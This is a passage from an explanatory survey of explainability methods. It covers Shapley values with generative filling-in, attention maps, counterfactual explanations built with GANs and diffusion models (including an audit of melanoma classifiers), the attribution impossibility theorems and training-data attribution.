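The drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, so the researchers could calculate the lowest possible error. Marginal filling-in exceeded this minimum by 0.0198 and the VAE by 0.0100. The VAE therefore removed only about half of the avoidable error, while the surrogate removed nearly all of it. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many evaluations of the model. However, researchers have to train a new surrogate for every model they explain, whereas one VAE can serve all models that use the same data. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) also uses a single VAE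 for all combinations of features, including mixtures of numbers and categories.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used generators that fill holes in photographs. Their method, FIDO, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the classifier's answer when a generator repaints everything else. Each pixel has a probability of being kept, and the method repeatedly draws a set of pixels to keep, fills in the others, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. The final probabilities form a map of the important pixels but, unlike Shapley values, they don't add up to the classifier's output.

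Chang and colleagues compared several ways of filling in the pixels on 50,000 images from ImageNet. They drew a box around the important pixels and calculated how often it failed to match a box that people had drawn around the object. A second measure, the *saliency metric*, gives lower, better scores to small boxes from which the classifier can still recognise the object.

| Replacement | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
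|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN, the strongest generator, came last when its maps were compared with human boxes and first in a test that removed pixels. Chang and colleagues consider the human boxes a poor standard because a classifier may need only a small part of an object. A box that always covered the central half of the image had an error of just 46.9%. In the other test, they removed the most important pixels first and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier's score fell. The GAN had an advantage here because it also replaced the removed pixels during the test. The VAE and the average of nearby pixels lacked this advantage but still outperformed the simpler replacements.

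The explanation can be only as good as the generator. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), adding a generator to LIME, another attribution method, made it more robust on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, roughly the images the generator could fill in well. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the more capable Stable Diffusion, but has to exclude closely related classes that the generator cannot draw correctly. It also repaints at most half of an image, because Stable Diffusion often adds another object when it repaints more.

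Even a perfect generator would not resolve the dispute about what to fill in. If a researcher removes a dog's head from a photograph, the generator may use the visible body to fill in another head. The classifier then still classifies the image as a dog, so the head gets little credit even if the classifier relies on it heavily. The same problem arises with the two equal features, where the first can be inferred from the second.

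*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) suggests a way to make such redundancy visible. It uses diffusion models to replace either the image or the text that a classifier receives, and reports the *interaction* between the two separately. For two features, this is

$$\Phi_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

With conditional filling-in, the interaction in the example is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Each feature is worth 0.5 alone, and the negative interaction shows that they supply the same information. The ordinary Shapley value splits the −0.5 equally between the features, which lowers each one's value from 0.5 to 0.25 without showing that the overlap is the reason.

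A classifier trained on generated content can also come to rely on that content. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) compares three classifiers for fragments of wall paintings, one of which was trained on fragments whose missing surroundings a program had filled in. For that classifier, 28.4% of the positive attribution fell on the filled-in area, compared with 9.6% and 10.6% for the other two.

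### Turning a generated output into a score

Shapley values divide a single number among the parts of an input, but a generator produces a whole image or text, so explaining its output requires choosing a score first. For a language model, the score could be the log-probability of one token or of the complete answer. For an image, it could be a classifier's confidence that the image shows a dog, or the distance between the image and one generated from a changed prompt. The choice affects the explanation. In the prompt "a golden dog on grass", the word "golden" may strongly affect the distance but have no effect on the classifier's confidence. Because image generators start from random noise, a comparison must also use the same noise for both prompts or average over many images.

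Once there is a score, existing attribution methods can apply. BIFOLD's *Making ML models more transparent* describes a version of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the score of a generated word and distributes it back through the network, layer by layer, to the input words. The researchers applied it to Mamba, a type of language model designed for long texts, and found that its predictions sometimes used information from several thousand words earlier. One could test such a result by removing the earlier passage and checking whether the prediction changes.

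### Cross-attention maps

For image generators, researchers often use a shortcut that doesn't require an explicit score. Stable Diffusion has *cross-attention* layers, in which each location in the image combines information from the words of the prompt. The weights are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where each row of $Q$ represents a location, each row of $K$ represents a word, and $d$ is the length of these rows. The softmax turns the scores at each location into positive weights that add up to 1. If "dog", "grass" and "a" have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at some location, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights for one word at all locations form a map of the image.

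In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) enlarged these maps to the size of the image and combined them across layers, attention heads (parallel sets of weights within a layer) and denoising steps. They tested whether the maps for nouns outlined the right objects, and asked people to rate the maps for words of every kind. They also used the maps to study the model's mistakes. For example, the maps for adjectives covered too much of the image, so a colour meant for one object could also affect its surroundings.

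Combining all the attention maps hides differences between them. According to *D-Fusion* (2025), the maps locate objects poorly in the early denoising steps, mark their positions in the middle steps, and shift to details such as a cat's face towards the end. Maps for words that do not name objects have no obvious meaning. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects the attention heads most relevant to a concept instead of averaging all of them. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) treats the maps as only a rough match between words and pixels, and adds a calibration step.

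These refinements may improve the outlines, but a map that outlines a dog does not show that the word "dog" caused the dog to appear. *BiasMap* (2025) describes a related method, OVAM, that can draw maps for words not in the prompt. For the prompt "a doctor", OVAM can mark the region associated with "man", although that word cannot have influenced the image. Even for words in the prompt, attention weights can be a misleading measure of influence, as they can in language models. In text-to-image models, a word's vector may also carry information from neighbouring words, because a text encoder has already processed the whole prompt.

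Changing the cross-attention maps provides stronger evidence. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) mentions Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that modifies these maps to preserve an image's layout when the text changes. The method's success shows that cross-attention helps determine the layout, but not that every highlighted pixel depends on the highlighted word.

### Changing the prompt

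Dropping words from the prompt avoids the need to look inside the generator. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, developed a method of this kind, gSMILE, for language models and for systems that edit an image according to a written instruction. It creates many altered prompts, runs the generator on each, and measures the distance $\Delta_j$ between the new output and the original one. For images, it compares representations from DINOv2 rather than pixels. It then fits a linear function $h_\theta$ that predicts this distance from the words that remain in each prompt, by minimising

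$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\big(h_\theta(z_j) - \Delta_j\big)^2, \qquad w_j = e^{-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2}$$

Here $J$ is the number of altered prompts, $z_j$ records which words are present in the $j$th one, and $\delta_j$ is its distance in meaning from the original prompt. The weight $w_j$ gives more influence to small changes, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls as $\delta_j$ grows.

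Take the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", which Dehghani uses, and suppose that only two words vary. If removing "snowing" changes the output by 0.8, removing "make" changes it by 0.1, and removing both changes it by 0.9, the fitted function is

$$h = 0.9 - 0.8\,z_{\text{snowing}} - 0.1\,z_{\text{make}}$$

The size of each coefficient measures the word's importance, so "snowing" matters eight times as much as "make". The result does not show how the word changed the image, since a distance of 0.8 could mean that the snow disappeared or that the image became a different scene.

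Dehghani tested gSMILE on language models including GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and on two image editors, and reported that the attributions were robust and agreed with human judgement. Neither property shows that the attributions are faithful. The accuracy test compares them with the words that people marked as important, but if a model ignored "rainy", a faithful explanation should give the word little weight even if people marked it. The stability test adds symbols such as "###" to the end of the prompt and checks that the attributions stay similar, but if the symbols changed how the model used the prompt, a faithful explanation should change too.

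The fidelity test is more relevant because it compares the distances that the linear function predicts with the measured ones. But it uses the same altered prompts used to fit the function, so a good score does not show that the function would predict the effect of a new change. gSMILE also discards altered prompts when the resulting change in the output is not statistically significant. This loses evidence about which words are unimportant, because removing an unimportant word should hardly change the output.

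### The impossibility theorems

Users may want to know whether increasing a feature would increase the output, but a positive credit does not show this, even when it is calculated correctly. Suppose that two models predict bicycle rentals from the temperature. Model A predicts 10 rentals for every degree above 0 °C. Model B predicts 15 for every degree from 0 °C to 25 °C, after which its prediction falls by 15 for every further degree. Both predict 0 at the reference temperature of 0 °C and 300 at 30 °C, so the temperature gets a credit of 300 in both models. But at 30 °C, one more degree would add 10 rentals to model A's prediction and subtract 15 from model B's.

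Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Moran and Aragam draw on this result when they object that many post-hoc tools do no better than random guessing. It covers attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a reference distribution. It is linear, in the sense used here, if, for a model that adds up separate functions of its features, it gives each feature the credit it would get from its own function alone. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. Steerling-8B's developers use integrated gradients for the words of a prompt.

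The theorems also assume that the feature varies continuously around the input under study and that the reference distribution includes values outside the range of interest, such as 0 °C in the example. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour under study within this range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement.

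Under these assumptions, one can choose any local behaviour and any credit, and there is a model that has both. The proof adjusts the model far from the input until the credit has the desired value, as model B's steeper rise below 25 °C does in the example. It follows that for any rule that infers local behaviour from the credit alone,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose a rule is meant to tell whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. If it is guaranteed to recognise every rising model at least 90% of the time, the highest rate it can guarantee for recognising every falling model is 10%, which is no better than ignoring the model and guessing "rising" at random 90% of the time. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model is sensitive to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

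These are worst-case guarantees, so they would matter less if the problematic models were rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features the model was sensitive to. Simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input could do better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods were close to random.

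Despite these theorems, attributions can still correctly describe how an output differs from its value at a reference input. The credit of 300, for example, correctly describes how each bicycle model's output differs between 0 °C and 30 °C. Local questions can also be answered, because the gradient, the slope of the output at the input itself, reliably predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. For linear models, the usual attributions also show the direction of a feature's effect.

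Conditional Shapley values fall outside the theorems when features are dependent. For the two equal features, linearity would require credits of 0.5 and 0, but conditional filling-in gives 0.25 and 0.25. Being outside the theorems doesn't make conditional values safer for predicting local behaviour, because with only one feature, as in the bicycle example, they are identical to marginal values and fail in the same way.

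Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change matters and then running the model on inputs with that change. This works well for prompts because a user can remove or replace a word, generate again from the same noise, and repeat the comparison with other noise to see whether the effect persists. The number of runs grows with the number of words and combinations tested, and the results apply only to the changes the user tried.

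## Counterfactual explanations produced by generative models

A *counterfactual explanation* is a minimally changed version of an input for which the model would have produced a different output. A researcher chooses the desired output, and a program searches for a change to the input that produces it. For a rejected loan application, the counterfactual might be the same application with a slightly higher income. For a face that a classifier labels "not smiling", it would be a similar face that the classifier labels "smiling". Most research on images uses this approach to explain classifiers, and the generative model is a tool for making the changed image.

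### Changes that nobody can see

According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), the search for a counterfactual has to balance *validity*, meaning the classifier gives the desired new answer, and *proximity*, meaning the changed image stays close to the original. An image can meet both criteria without explaining the classifier's decision.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 65,536 pixels in a greyscale image by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into the probability of a smile. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If we raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.004 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, the score rises by 65,536 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 2.6. A face that scored −1.3 now scores 1.3, and the probability of a smile goes from 21% to 79%, although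 the image looks the same. Researchers call such an image an *adversarial example*. It shows that the classifier is fragile, but a person looking at it can't tell whether the classifier normally responds to the mouth, the eyes or the background.

A generative model restricts the search for a counterfactual to more natural changes, because the program changes a latent variable and decodes the result instead of adjusting each pixel separately. A decoder trained on faces can produce smiles, glasses and wrinkles, but it is poor at producing thousands of tiny coordinated pixel changes. The program therefore has to change the classifier's output with a kind of variation that occurs in real photographs.

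### Factors that affect the classifier

O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a generative model specifically to separate the variation that matters to a classifier from the variation that doesn't. Their generator $g$ has two groups of latent factors. The $K$ factors in $\alpha$ should affect the classifier's answer $Y$, and the $L$ factors in $\beta$ should cover everything else needed to produce realistic data:

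$$(\alpha, \beta) \rightarrow X = g(\alpha, \beta) \rightarrow Y = f(X)$$

The classifier $f$ stays fixed. Training needs its class probabilities and their gradients, but no labels for the factors. It maximises

$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big)$$

The term $D$ measures how similar the generated data are to the real data. For images, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues use the VAE objective. $I(\alpha; Y)$ is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing $\alpha$ reduces uncertainty about the classifier's output. Suppose $\alpha$ determines whether the left side of a digit is open or closed, with equal probability. The classifier outputs "8" with probability 0.9 for closed digits and 0.1 for open ones. Without knowing $\alpha$, both outputs are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing $\alpha$ reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information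 is 0.53 bits. A factor that changes only stroke thickness, which does not affect this classifier's output, would have zero mutual information.

Mutual information normally measures association, and an explanation should describe causes. The causal counterpart is *information flow*:

$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \int p(\alpha) \sum_y p(y \mid do(\alpha)) \log \frac{p(y \mid do(\alpha))}{\int p(\alpha')\,p(y \mid do(\alpha'))\,d\alpha'}\; d\alpha$$

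Information flow compares the classifier's answers after setting $\alpha$ to one value with the average over all values. In this generator, $\alpha$ has no causes and is independent of $\beta$, so setting $\alpha$ to a value gives the same distribution of answers as observing that value. Information flow therefore equals the mutual information between $\alpha$ and the answers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prefer information flow to the average causal effect because the average can miss a dependence. For example, if a classifier answered "8" for very low and very high values of a factor and "3" in between, the effects of raising the factor could cancel out, although the factor would determine the answer.

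The weight $\lambda$ controls how realistic the images have to be. If it is too low, the factors may describe combinations that never occur in the data. If it is too high, the classifier has too little influence on training. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this with simple linear generators and data that vary equally in all directions. For a classifier with a straight boundary, they prove that the best $\alpha$ moves the data directly across the boundary, while the $\beta$ factors move them parallel to it. A classifier that requires two conditions at once is harder to explain. With a small $\lambda$, two causal factors point diagonally towards the region where both conditions hold. A larger $\lambda$ separates their directions until each factor mostly corresponds to one condition.

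A stepwise procedure sets the number of factors. It starts with only $\beta$ factors and adds more until the generated data stop becoming more realistic, which fixes the total. Each later step converts one $\beta$ factor into an $\alpha$ factor and raises $\lambda$ until realism returns to about its earlier level. The procedure stops when another conversion no longer increases the information flow, and it keeps the settings from just before that conversion.

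For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, this gave one causal factor, seven others and $\lambda$ = 0.05. Changing the causal factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits and flipped the classifier's prediction. Changing the other factors altered properties such as thickness and slant, but not the prediction. Attribution maps cannot separate these cases well, because the same pixels show both a loop and its thickness.

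A second experiment used a classifier for T-shirts, dresses and coats, and the procedure selected two causal factors and four others. Most of the information flow came from the causal factors, but this mainly confirms that training achieved its goal. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also replaced one factor at a time with a random value. The classifier's accuracy fell substantially when the replaced factor was causal and hardly changed otherwise.

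The two causal factors may not be meaningful individually because, as in factor analysis, the model could rotate them into each other without changing their joint mutual information with the classifier's output. The explanation also depends on the images used to train the generator. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that these can differ from the classifier's training data, in which case the factors describe what affects the classifier's output on the new dataset. If the classifier relies on a hospital's watermark but no image in that dataset has one, no factor will represent it.

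### From style coordinates to diffusion models

The factors could also produce a counterfactual for a single image, by holding $\beta$ fixed and changing $\alpha$ until the classifier's prediction changes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. StylEx, which Lang and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies a similar idea to larger images. It trains a StyleGAN2 generator and an encoder so that the classifier classifies a reconstructed image the same way as the original. A search then changes the generator's style coordinates one at a time and selects those that most affect the classifier's output. Users look at the resulting images to work out what each coordinate does.

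Training a GAN for every classifier takes a lot of computation. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) instead search the latent space of an existing generator without retraining it. This generator may have been trained on different images than the classifier, so it might be unable to vary a feature that the classifier relies on.

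Newer methods mostly use diffusion models. DiME adds noise to the original image and removes it again, while the classifier's gradient pushes each denoising step towards the desired answer. This is slow, according to *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), because the classifier was trained on clean images, so DiME has to denoise the picture completely before it can calculate each gradient. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one step, which is quicker but less accurate. ACE starts with an adversarial change and passes the gradients through noising and denoising, which avoids adversarial directions, according to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025). RCSB limits the edit to selected regions, and *MaskDiME* (2026) updates the region during denoising.

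The strongest recent results on realism come from *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026). CLEAR compresses the image with a VAE, mixes the code with noise, and turns it back into an image in 20 steps. At each step, one network calculates the direction towards a realistic image, and the classifier's gradient gives the direction towards the desired answer. If the two partly oppose each other, CLEAR weakens only the opposing part of the classifier's direction, and removes that part entirely once the cosine between the directions falls to −0.5. A map of the pixels that most affect the classifier's output determines where edits may occur, and CLEAR copies all pixels outside this area from the original.

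The table compares how well several methods add or remove a smile in photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. COUT is a second measure of validity. To compute it, the changed pixels are gradually inserted into the original, starting with the largest changes. COUT is high if the classifier changes its prediction early.

| Method | Answers flipped | Face similarity | FID | COUT |
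|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 18.1 | 0.65 |
| ACE | 95.0% | 0.89 | 3.21 | 0.55 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 0.94 | 3.04 | 0.83 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 0.94 | 2.51 | 0.69 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 0.94 | 2.18 | 0.65 |

CLEAR is also 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. When changing a person's apparent age, CLEAR flipped every prediction and again had the lowest FID, but RCSB preserved the face better (0.96 against 0.91).

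These scores don't establish that the changes explain the classifier. The invisible change to the grey picture would probably do very well in the first three columns, because it changes the classifier's answer, preserves the face and keeps the photograph realistic. It would do worse on COUT, because the change consists of small alterations to very many pixels. CLEAR does not lead on that measure.

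### What a causal model adds

Changing one attribute of an object often changes others. In Morpho-MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with adjustable thickness, brightness and slant, researchers can generate the data so that thicker strokes are brighter. A *deep structural causal model* combines equations for such attributes with a neural network that generates the image. It computes a counterfactual by inferring the noise behind an observed image, intervening on an attribute, and regenerating the image with the same noise.

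Suppose the brightness of a digit is $i = 60 + 30t + \nu$, where $t$ is its thickness and $\nu$ is noise, and we ask what a digit with $t = 2$ and $i = 130$ would have looked like with a thickness of 4. The first step solves the equation for this digit's noise, $\nu = 130 - 120 = 10$. The second sets $t$ to 4, so the brightness becomes 60 + 120 + 10 = 190. In the third, the generator $G$ draws the digit with the new attributes $a'$:

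$$x' = G(E(x, a), a')$$

The encoder $E$ estimates the handwriting style from the original image $x$ and its attributes $a$, and reusing this style keeps the digit recognisably the same. An editor that ignored the causal relation would leave the brightness at 130 and produce an unusually pale thick digit. An editor that relied on correlation could wrongly thicken the strokes when a user changed only the brightness.

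*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) argues that explanations should include the downstream effects of changing a feature, and that ordinary generators cannot predict these effects because they are trained only on observations. Like causal Shapley values, explanations that include these effects show how the classifier would respond to a change in the world, such as people writing with thicker strokes. Testing whether the classifier itself responds to thickness or brightness requires changing each separately.

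*Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference* (Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) builds explanations from two existing causal models. DeepSCM (2020) generates images with a VAE, and ImageCFGen (2022) uses a GAN with an added encoder. The paper that introduced ImageCFGen had already used it to examine an attractiveness classifier, and found that making a face bald lowered the score.

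Taylor-Melanson and colleagues searched for counterfactual digits in two ways. One uses the classifier's gradients to find a suitable mixture of digit labels. The other uses only the classifier's predictions and gradually replaces the original label with the desired one, stopping at the first mixture that changes the prediction. They compared both with two methods from OmnixAI, an open-source toolkit. They scored the changed images with IM1, which divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the desired class by that of one trained on the original class. A value below 1 means that the changed image looks more like the desired class than the original.

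| Method | IM1 with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| ImageCFGen, with gradients | 0.649 ± 0.007 |
| DeepSCM, with gradients | 0.650 ± 0.008 |
| ImageCFGen, answers only | 1.112 ± 0.010 |
| DeepSCM, answers only | 1.240 ± 0.016 |
| OmnixAI, contrastive | 1.542 ± 0.010 |
| OmnixAI, counterfactual | 2.886 ± 0.034 |

Taylor-Melanson and colleagues name ImageCFGen with gradients as the best method, but its interval overlaps with DeepSCM's. The search without gradients scores worse partly because it stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes, when the digit still resembles the original class. Larger changes therefore score better on IM1, although a counterfactual explanation is supposed to make the smallest change that alters the prediction.

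They also trained more classifiers from different random initializations and measured how often these agreed with the original about the changed images. An adversarial change often exploits one classifier's weights and fails on another. The two gradient-based methods had the highest agreement. However, if the original classifier relied on a peculiar feature that the others ignored, a faithful counterfactual would change that feature and fail the test.

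The results support using a generator, but the study doesn't measure the benefit of making it causal. The searches changed only the digit label, so the relation between thickness and brightness played no part, and Taylor-Melanson and colleagues did not compare their models with a non-causal generator.

### Physicians interpret the counterfactuals

Few attributes of a medical image have known causal equations, and researchers may not know which attributes to consider. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) asked dermatologists to identify the attributes. The team examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version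 of a competition winner. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate GAN for each classifier on each of two datasets, one of dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and one of clinical photographs from ordinary cameras. Each GAN receives an image and a target for the classifier's output, such as a probability of malignancy between 0.9 and 1. It is trained to generate a new image that looks real and for which the classifier gives roughly the target output. The GAN must also be able to turn the new image back into approximately the original.

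The GAN made two images from each original, one that the classifier considered benign and one that it considered malignant. DeGrave and colleagues discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists removed images with visible flaws, and an original stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. The final set contained 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals. The dermatologists then independently said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and how the two differed, without knowing which image was which. They first described the differences in their own words, and later could also choose from a list compiled from these descriptions.

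| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
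| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varies | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on clinical ones | May indicate the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Varies | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant on clinical images | Not an established sign |

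A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. ModelDerm responded to it in the opposite way on dermoscopic images, which is less surprising given that it was trained only on clinical photographs. The dermatologists also found that skin texture influenced some classifiers. In one case, Scanoma misclassified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

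How often a difference appears is only a rough guide to its importance. The dermatologists could miss a subtle change that strongly affects a classifier, and an attribute such as hair can appear often only if it is relevant to many of the images. The results also apply to original images for which all the generators worked well.

### Separating the classifier from the generator

In one example from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, a classifier stops labelling a person as blond after an edit adds a beard. The classifier may have learned that people with beards are rarely blond. But the beard could also be a side effect of how the generator darkens hair, much as adding glasses can make a face look older. Reddy and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, note that counterfactuals become harder to generate as attributes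 in the training data become more strongly confounded.

If an edit darkens the hair and adds a beard, testing each change separately can show which of them affects the classifier's prediction. Suppose the classifier assigns the original image a 90% probability of being blond and the fully edited image 10%. If dark hair alone also gives 10% and a beard alone leaves the probability at 90%, the generator added a beard that does not affect the prediction. If a beard alone lowers the probability to 40%, the beard does affect it.

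*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov et al., 2026) objects that counterfactuals from generators explain one black box with another. The study tested a GAN that turns images classified as healthy into images classified as diseased. On brain scans and skin lesions, the GAN's outputs resembled one another much more closely than the original images did. The GAN had apparently learned one standard transformation that made the classifier predict disease, so its outputs revealed little about how the classifier responds to individual patients.

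DeGrave and colleagues addressed part of this problem by changing how they trained their GANs. In their earlier method, the discriminator compared a generated "malignant" image with real images that the classifier considered malignant. If those images often contained a ruler, the GAN could make its images more convincing by drawing rulers, even if the classifier ignored them. In the new version, the discriminator compares every generated image with real images of all kinds, so training no longer rewards this. A GAN could still add an irrelevant change that makes a relevant one look more natural.

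The benign and malignant images in each pair also serve as controls for each other. If a GAN blurs everything it produces, both images will be blurred, and the dermatologists will not record blur as a difference. DeGrave and colleagues also retrained generators and found that the same attributes changed, so the changes are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, they used the same photographs, so the retrained generators could have learned the same misleading correlations.

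Comparing classifiers gives better evidence. Pinker images scored as more benign with DeepDerm but more malignant with Scanoma, although the generators for both classifiers were trained with the same settings on the same dermoscopic images. A correlation in those images would not by itself explain these opposite effects.

The most direct way to check a counterfactual explanation is to edit the images without the generator. DeGrave and colleagues used a fixed colour formula to shift the tint of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker versions lowered DeepDerm's output and raised Scanoma's, matching the counterfactuals. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This confirms that colour affects the classifiers' outputs. Most of the other attributes lack such a test, because no comparable formula can, for example, add an irregular pigment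 network without changing anything else.

Encoding and regenerating an image can change a classifier's prediction even without an edit. Researchers can check for this by running the classifier on an unedited reconstruction before attributing a changed prediction to an edit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reported this baseline for their clothing classifier. CLEAR avoids the problem outside the edited area by copying the original pixels, but the area inside still passes through the VAE.

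Kelly and colleagues do not use a generative model. For an image classified as healthy, their program finds the most similar image classified as diseased and identifies a small set of pixels that are enough for that classification. It then gradually shifts a patch of the healthy image towards the brightness values of those pixels, enlarging the patch if the classification does not change. On brain scans, the better of two versions succeeded in 85% of cases within a fixed distance from the original image, more often than the GAN or a diffusion model within the same distance. On skin lesions, it succeeded in 67% of cases within a wider limit, but the generative methods succeeded more often when still larger changes were allowed.

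Kelly and colleagues' program keeps the brightness values but discards their spatial arrangement, so the altered patch need not resemble a tumour. They accept this because they want to find out what the classifier will label as disease, even if it is medically meaningless. The resulting explanation is more clearly about the classifier, but it brings back some of the problem with adversarial examples. A physician who sees that a slightly brighter patch changes the classification learns that the classifier can fail, but not necessarily which features it uses on real tumours.

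Even when a change clearly affects the classifier, people may disagree about what it represents. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the darker surrounding skin in their malignant images reflected skin tone or lighting, because the generators may have combined the two. If the classifiers relied directly on skin tone, they would be more likely to call a lesion malignant on dark skin. Relying on lighting could also disadvantage people with dark skin, because camera makers often adjust their colour settings for light skin. Photographing the same lesions under different lighting would help separate these explanations, since each patient's skin tone would stay the same.

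## Tracing an output to its training data

Darkening a lesion in an image shows how a trained classifier responds, but not which training photographs made it respond that way. For a generative model, the question is usually which training examples influenced a particular output. Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a lighthouse in a storm, and a photographer learns that one of her pictures was in its training data. She might claim that the output copies her picture, that the two look alike, that the model would have produced something else without her picture, or that the developer owes her credit or payment.

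| Claim | Evidence | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| The output copies a record | A match too long or detailed to be a coincidence | Exact text search, search for near-identical images |
| The output resembles a record | High similarity on a stated measure | Nearest neighbours, prototypes, PXGen |
| The output would change without the record | Retraining without it, or an estimate of the result | Influence functions, TRAK, unlearning |
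| The developer owes the author something | Law, contracts and moral argument | None |

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. If the training data contain ten copies of the photograph, the output may copy it exactly, but removing one copy would probably change nothing. A photograph of a waterfall might improve how the model draws spray, though it looks nothing like the lighthouse.

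Measurement cannot settle the last claim, because two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the developer needed the photographer's permission. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attribution could help divide royalties from generated music. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) cautions that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation. A royalty contract could use such scores, but someone would first have to decide that influence deserves payment.

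### Copies and resemblances

A model has *memorised* a record if it can reproduce that record almost exactly. Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted memorised training images from diffusion models. For text, searching the training data for passages identical to the output can find candidate sources, if the data are available and can be searched fast enough.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) provides such a search for the OLMo language models, whose training data are open. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. If the training text is "the cat sat", the index contains "cat sat", "sat" and "the cat sat". The phrase "cat slept" would come directly after "cat sat", and comparing the two shows that the longest match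 is "cat". The program repeats this search from every position in the model's answer, keeps the matches made up of the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

In one example, a model solving a competition problem calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, using a line that also appeared in its training data. The match makes the correct step less impressive, though the model might have got it right without that document. The developers warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. In their own test, which measured only relevance, a human expert rated the top document for each of 98 conversations at 1.90 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top five at 1.43. The developers later adjusted the settings with GPT-4o as the judge.

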